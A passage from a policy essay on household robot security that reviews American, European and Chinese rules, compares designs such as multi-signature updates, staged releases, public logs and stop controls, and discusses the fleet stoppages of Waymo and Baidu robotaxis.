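Britain's narrower law requires makers to say how long they will provide updates, but they can comply by announcing a short period. China published a national standard for the information security of service robots in 2025. It is only recommended, so makers can ignore it unless a customer or another rule requires it. Since two Chinese companies, AGIBOT and Unitree, together ship most of the world's humanoids, a mandatory version might improve robot security more than any European law.

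### American import rules and robot bills

The United States has no general federal law that requires consumer robots to be secure. Since 2020, California has required connected devices to have "reasonable" security features, such as a different password for each device. Federal measures have focused on where robots are made, as the earlier drone bans did.

New models of foreign-produced mobile robots have needed an exemption from the Pentagon since July 2026. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that a robot counts as American only if it is made in an American factory and American parts make up more than 65% of the total cost of its components, rising to 75% in 2029. A robot assembled in Texas mostly from foreign parts is therefore foreign-produced, even if the foreign parts all come from allied countries.

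The FCC's July notice cited a warning from national security agencies that attackers could "remotely commandeer the robots". The exemption process addresses this only partly. According to Sidley, applicants must disclose their ownership and the source of their onboard software. They must also say how many people they will hire in the United States, how much factory space they will add and how much they will invest, but these commitments don't make a server harder to break into.

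Some makers have accepted the terms. According to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026), the first exemptions went to four Husqvarna lawnmowers on 9 September. By the end of October, 13 makers had exemptions. *US-Saugroboter-Bann* (Schock, 2026) reports that only one of them, the American start-up Matic, makes robot vacuums. The waiver that lets already authorised robots receive security patches covers software but not hardware, so a maker could not use it to replace a vulnerable chip.

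In June 2026 three members of the House introduced a narrower measure, the GUARD Act, which would make security agencies review humanoid and four-legged robots from China and other designated adversaries. Robots that the agencies had not reviewed within a year would automatically face restrictions, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security fears* (2026). When a House subcommittee discussed the bill in July, the head of a trade association for makers of uncrewed vehicles urged quick action. Days later the FCC restricted robots from every foreign country, so the bill would now change much less.

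A different proposal with the same short name would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries. It is in the annual defence bill that the House passed on 22 July (Cleary Trade Watch, *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List*, 2026). By mid-October a Senate committee had passed its own version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Senator Tom Cotton has proposed a broader ban on purchase and use by all federal agencies and their contractors (WFMD). These proposals would fill a gap, because the FCC listing doesn't affect what the federal government itself buys.

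Import rules can also concentrate the market. Morningstar analyst Kangyuxiao Li, quoted in ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026), expects the restrictions to protect American developers from price competition without slowing Chinese developers much. If two or three companies then supplied most American homes, an intruder who compromised one company could take over more robots.

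### Whether the rules work, and whom they burden

Limited evidence suggests that makers respond to security rules. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, found that about one in ten consumer device makers had published a policy for receiving reports of security flaws in 2018, and just over a quarter had in 2022. Britain announced plans for a security law during that period, but the law did not take effect until 2024, so the rise may reflect anticipation of the law or a change in professional habits. Most makers still had no such policy in 2022, and one company, Hypershell, was openly refusing reports in 2026.

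It is too early to judge the European rules, because the reporting duty is less than three months old and the duties most likely to change a robot's design do not take effect for another year. The American listing has affected where some companies plan to build robots, but nobody has shown that it has made the robots more secure.

Critics usually object that such rules favour large companies. If documents and tests cost $500,000 for each model, a maker that sells 100,000 robots pays $5 per robot, while one that sells 1,000 pays $500. Small makers might leave the market, which would mean fewer fleets and less variety in software. The European Commission estimated in 2022 that the Cyber Resilience Act would cost about €29 billion in total and could reduce the cost of security incidents by €180 billion to €290 billion a year. Even if the benefits were a tenth of that, the act would be worthwhile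 overall, but a maker that sells 1,000 robots would still pay far more per robot than a large one. The act gives small firms some relief, including an exemption from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

Open-source developers had a stronger complaint, which was that the draft act could make volunteers responsible for code they had given away. The Python Software Foundation, which looks after a widely used programming language, gave this warning in 2023. Lawmakers then exempted free software developed outside any business and set lighter rules for "stewards", the organisations that support it. Stewards don't face fines, and ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* indicates that their reporting duties will start later than makers' duties. A robot maker that builds free code into its product has to check that code, so the company that earns money from the code bears the cost.

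The Product Liability Directive similarly exempts free software supplied outside a business. An owner who replaces a robot's software with a volunteer project may therefore have nobody to claim against if the new software causes an injury.

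## Ways to divide control among household, maker and state

Even if a law makes a company pay for bad security, the company can still command every robot it has sold. Engineers can change this by giving different people different powers over the same machine. The table shows one reasonable division and what could go wrong with it.

| Power | Who might hold it | If a holder is careless | If a holder is hostile | If a hacker gets in |
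|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Household | One robot does damage | One robot becomes a weapon | One robot, or more if the phone app has a flaw |
| Update | Maker and outside laboratories, jointly | A bad update may get through | One holder can obstruct a patch but can't install malware alone | The hacker needs two keys |
| Stop | Anyone present, plus the maker and a regulator remotely | Needless stops | Someone strands a person who relies on the robot | A whole fleet may halt |
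| Observe | Household, with fault counts for the maker | Footage leaks from one home | One person spies on the rest of the family | Footage from one home, and fault counts from all |

### Commands that stay in the house

A household robot can follow a spoken request to clear the table without using the internet, because its own computer can turn the speech into text, plan the task and move the arms. Commands sent while the owner is away do have to cross the internet, but the maker's server doesn't need to be able to read or change them. The owner pairs a phone with the robot once, while standing next to it, and the two devices exchange keys. The phone then encrypts and signs each command, and the server passes it on. The robot checks the signature before it acts, so an intruder on the server could block commands but not forge them.

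This would have made the Shark flaw much less serious, but it has two weak points. The maker usually writes the phone app, so a malicious new version could sign commands the owner never gave. The maker can also remove the signature check with an update, so keeping commands in the house protects people from the maker only if someone else also has some control over updates.

### Updates that need more than one signature

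A maker normally signs its updates with a private key, which is a long secret number. The maker's computer calculates a short fingerprint of the update file and uses the private key to produce a signature for it. The robot calculates the fingerprint again and checks the signature with the matching public key it holds, so it will reject a file altered after signing.

*Automotive HSMs* (2026) describes the usual arrangement in cars, where the carmaker holds a root key that authorises the other signing keys. It warns that an attacker who stole the root key could spread malicious software with valid signatures on a large scale.

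Suppose instead that three organisations each hold a key and the robot requires signatures from any two. If each key has an independent 1% chance of theft in a year, the chance that a thief gets at least two is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

or about 0.03%. Requiring all three would cut the risk to one in a million, but then any one organisation could block an urgent patch by losing its key or refusing to sign. If each had a 1% chance of being unable to sign, the chance of a blocked patch would be about 3%, compared with 0.03% when any two are enough.

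The keys are rarely this independent. The three organisations might rent the same cloud service, buy the same key-storage device or hire the same contractor.

| Arrangement (illustrative figures) | Yearly chance that a thief can sign an update |
|---|---|
| One key | 1% |
| Any two of three independent keys | 0.03% |
| The same, but 0.2 percentage points of each key's risk come from a system they share | 0.22% |
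| All three keys on one server with a 1% chance of a break-in | 1% |

Carmakers already have a published standard for splitting keys, called Uptane, which uses two separate stores. People run the first, which holds the approved software, and keep its most important keys offline. The second is an automated server that tells each car what to install. The car's main computer accepts an update only if both stores have signed for it, so an attacker who takes over the server still can't introduce new software. Simpler computers in the car may check only the server's signature, which leaves them less protected. A robot maker could easily repeat this weakness in cheap motor controllers.

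The deployment guide for Uptane suggests having at least five of eight administrators sign any change to the root keys, and three of four sign new software. It points out that extra keys add no security if they are all online on the same server, because whoever breaks in can use all of them. After a serious key theft, it recommends updating cars by hand, for instance at a dealer, because the company can't be sure who controls a car it reaches remotely.

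Eight administrators at one company are a good defence against thieves, but a poor one against the company's chief executive or a government that can give the company orders. *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, a guide from the update service Foundries.io, describes a commercial product that goes a little further by letting the customer keep its own signing key offline. But that customer is normally a business that makes or manages devices, so the household still has no key.

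*Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that could require approval from a robot's manufacturer, its customer and a regulator before the robot installs a new skill. In laptop tests, the prototype's strict mode refused every package that was forged, altered or from an unknown publisher. Requiring two or three signatures produced the same results as requiring one, because none of the simulated attackers had stolen a valid key. The tests therefore show that requiring extra signatures does no harm, but they don't measure how much it helps.

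By default, the prototype also warns about unsigned packages but installs them anyway, and few households would change that setting. A stolen key has to be deleted at every site. Across a million homes, a minority would miss that update, as with any other patch, and would still trust the key.

A household key would be weak protection if most owners approved whatever the maker sent. If 80% did, a thief with only the maker's key could install a malicious update on 800,000 of a million robots. It would be safer to give one key each to the maker and two independent laboratories, require two keys for any update, and let the household refuse or postpone it. The laboratories could then still approve a patch if the maker went bankrupt. If the maker and the laboratories were in three different countries, no single government could order two signatures, although many governments would dislike letting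 two foreign laboratories install software in their citizens' homes.

A signature proves who approved a file but doesn't show that the file is safe. Neither Uptane nor the prototype covers the case in which a trusted publisher signs software that already contains malware. A laboratory that signs software without testing it protects against little besides theft. An attacker can also resend an old, validly signed version that has a known flaw. Uptane uses version numbers and expiry dates to counter this. Qin and colleagues caught 96.6% of such attempts with an optional check switched on, and none without it.

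### Staged release and public logs

In a staged release, the maker first sends an update to perhaps 1,000 of its million robots. Those robots report falls, crashes and presses of the stop button, and a program compares the rate of these events with the rate among robots on the old version. If the rate rises above a set limit, the program halts the release and the 1,000 robots go back to the old software. Otherwise the update goes to 10,000 robots, then 100,000, then the rest.

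Suppose a bad update makes one robot in 500 drop something on its first day. If the first 1,000 robots get the update, the chance that at least one drops something that day is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, so the maker would probably notice. It would almost certainly notice among the next 10,000. If the update affects only one robot in 100,000 a day, there is just a 1% chance that the problem shows up in the first 1,000 that day.

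Staged release protects against honest mistakes, which is why CrowdStrike adopted it, but an attacker can get around it by writing malware that does nothing for a month. An attacker who controls the release server could also skip the stages. To prevent that, each robot could wait for a random period, which it sets itself, before installing an update, unless a laboratory has signed a statement that the patch is urgent.

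The robot also needs a trustworthy record of when the maker released the update, which a public log can provide. The maker adds the fingerprint of every update to a list that anyone can read. Each new entry depends mathematically on the earlier ones, so people who keep copies can tell if someone later deletes or changes an entry. Robots install only updates that are on the list. A government that wanted to turn one dissident's robot into a listening device would have to publish the fingerprint of the software it used, and researchers could ask why only one robot had received it.

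Sigstore, a system for signing ordinary software, already keeps a public log of this kind. The robot prototype has none, which Qin and colleagues count among its weaknesses. Uptane records the software on each car in the maker's private database. A log is also useful only if people watch it. The fingerprint of a new AI model doesn't reveal how the model behaves, so somebody has to test the model.

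The robot software company OpenMind has tried a different kind of public record. Its chief executive writes in *How do you trust a robot you've never met?* (Liphardt, 2025) that its robots run open-source code and download "immutable guardrails" from the Ethereum blockchain when they start. Anybody can check the rules. But a robot can download a rule against harming people and still misunderstand or ignore it, and an update could stop the robot from downloading the rules at all. If a rule turned out to be badly written, its permanence would be a disadvantage.

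### Force limits and a button for anyone present

A maker can build limits on speed and force into a robot's hardware by putting a small separate controller between the main computer and the motors. When the computer commands more force than the limit allows, the controller passes on only the permitted amount. If the controller has no wireless connection and its program is in memory that nobody can rewrite, a hijacker who controls the main computer still can't exceed the limit. But the maker can't correct a mistake in the program remotely either, so a badly chosen limit could mean a physical recall.

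A stop button needs similar independence. Cutting the power immediately could make a 66-pound humanoid collapse onto a toddler or drop a person it was lifting. Factory machines often come to a controlled halt before losing power, which the international standard IEC 60204-1 calls a category 1 stop. Pressing a home robot's stop button could signal the robot to put down its load and kneel, and start a timer that cuts the motors' power a few seconds later, whatever the software does. Brakes could hold the joints in place if the robot was still carrying somebody.

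A guest, a child or a burglar could also press the button. For most chores, this is a minor drawback. Someone who depends on the robot to breathe or eat would need another source of help, which they should have anyway because robots break down.

### When a whole fleet stops at once

Stopping is not always safe. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes send a request to a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars stayed stopped in the road until they received a reply.

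City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). Some cars must have stopped more than once, because *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) puts the number of cars at 800 to 1,000. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, lists at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car. Waymo cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

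City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Some robotaxis also blocked others, and Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, pointed out that remote staff who treat each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam.

Waymo helped end the trouble by centrally ordering its cars to pull over and park, then bringing them back to its depots in groups. It has since added a way to tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without asking remote staff. This adds one more message that an intruder could try to fake, but the extra risk is probably small because Waymo could already direct its cars.

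A similar failure hit Baidu's driverless taxis in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. At least 100 cars stopped, according to a police officer quoted by Reuters (2026). Some stopped in the middle of fast roads and other drivers ran into them, but nobody was hurt. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed a passenger whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost contact with the company's servers. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Baidu had still not published the cause.

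After the Wuhan failure, China stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars for several months. A draft mandatory national standard, finished in June, would require a car's own computer to handle a lost connection or a failure of remote help, according to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). The same rule would suit home robots, because a robot that is helping someone down the stairs when the connection fails should finish the job before it stops.

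Separate owners would have made little difference in either city if their cars had all waited for answers from the same servers.

### Who should hold the remote stop

An attacker could deliberately cause the same disruption as the power cut. The key that authorises a remote stop should therefore be separate from the keys for commands and updates, so that someone who stole it could halt the robots but not steer them.

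It is hard to decide how many organisations should hold a key that can stop the whole fleet of robots. If a maker, a regulator and the police each held a key that worked alone, and each key had an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that a thief could stop every robot that year would be about 3%. Requiring two keys would reduce this to about 0.03%, but could delay the response to a hijacking if the second holder was asleep. As a compromise, one holder could be allowed to stop the robots in a single district for an hour, with two required for anything wider or longer. In a country where the police might switch off a critic's care robot, a regulator that answers to a court would be a better key holder than the police.

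A hijacker might block the stop signal or install software that ignores it. The separate motor controller could guard against both by requiring a signed permit that expires unless the holders renew it. If the permit lasted one minute, a short server failure would freeze every robot, much as in Wuhan, while a month-long permit could let a hijacker control the robots for weeks. A day might be reasonable for housework, but it is far too long to stop a coordinated attack, so permits can only back up a direct stop signal.

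### RAND's list of possible mandates

In the RAND study, Vermeer and colleagues list examples of rules that governments might impose on mobile robots, all of which would need careful study. No country appears to require all of them.

| Proposed rule | Main benefit | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Updates only at authorised wired charging stations | Nobody can update a robot from the street or while it is working | Slow if the station is offline, and weak against stolen keys if it is online |
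| Wireless signals only from authorised controllers | Fewer ways in for an attacker | A channel that reaches every robot is a valuable target |
| Beacons that broadcast location and status | People nearby can tell whether a robot is working normally | A hijacked robot could broadcast a false status |
| Receivers for keep-away signals | Robots avoid refineries and other sensitive places | Someone with a copied transmitter could drive robots away from where people need them |
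| Receivers for safe-shutdown signals | Authorities can end a hijacking | A thief could halt the fleet |
| Least functionality, meaning only the features a job needs | Any misuse does less harm | Customers want general-purpose robots |

Vermeer and colleagues expect wired updating to help with urgent patches, because every robot has to charge. They are right if the charging station is connected to the internet, since most working robots would need charging, and so get the patch, within a day. But an attacker with the signing keys could send malware to the same stations. If the stations are offline, somebody has to carry the update to each home. Uptane gives the example of a carmaker posting USB drives to owners. If a million robots were vulnerable, a week in the post would add seven million robot-days of exposure. The best version is probably a connected station with split signing keys, since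 the cable prevents attacks from nearby and splitting the keys protects against attacks through the maker.

The proposed wireless rules also conflict. One would ban wireless reception except over an encrypted channel for an authorised controller or "overwatch authority". Another would make such a channel compulsory, so that people could steer a malfunctioning or hijacked robot away from danger. If one authority could steer every make of robot, they would all belong to a single fleet, however many makers there were. Letting the authority stop robots but not steer them would keep most of the benefit. Drones would still need somewhere safe to land, and Vermeer and colleagues suggest that they first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and finally move to a safe area.

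Under the principle of least functionality, Vermeer and colleagues would give a robot only the computing power its job requires, because a hijacker can do less with a machine that can't run a large AI model. This conflicts with keeping commands in the house, since a robot with a weak computer has to send more of its processing to a server and depends on that server, as the stalled taxis did. A sensible minimum is enough onboard computing to interpret simple commands, finish a movement safely and stop.

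### How the designs compare at low and high thresholds

Most of these designs make it harder to take over many robots at once, but they do much less to stop an owner who can cause a catastrophe with a single robot.

| Design | If one robot is enough | If it takes 500,000 robots | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands processed on the robot | No help, and hides misuse from the maker | Strong help against an intruder on the server | Partly in use |
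| Split signing keys | Some help, by making it harder for an owner to replace the software | Strong help if the keys are independent | Published standard for cars, prototype for robots |
| Staged release | Little help | Good against mistakes, weak against delayed malware | Common for ordinary software |
| Public update log | Little help | Helps if people examine the entries | In use for ordinary software |
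| Limits on speed and force | Little help against delicate work | Reduces the harm each robot can do | In use, but rarely beyond the maker's control |
| Stop button for anyone present | Helps only if someone is there | Helps in occupied homes | Standard on factory machines |
| Remote stop | Probably too late | Strong help if it works within minutes | In use in taxi fleets, proposed as a mandate for robots |

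The same feature can have opposite effects at the two thresholds. Letting households restart their robots after a remote stop prevents a thief with the stop key from leaving a million disabled people without help for long, but it also lets a murderous owner restart a robot that the police have just stopped. A regulator could allow local restarts for ordinary home robots and forbid them for the few machines skilled enough to do dangerous laboratory work.
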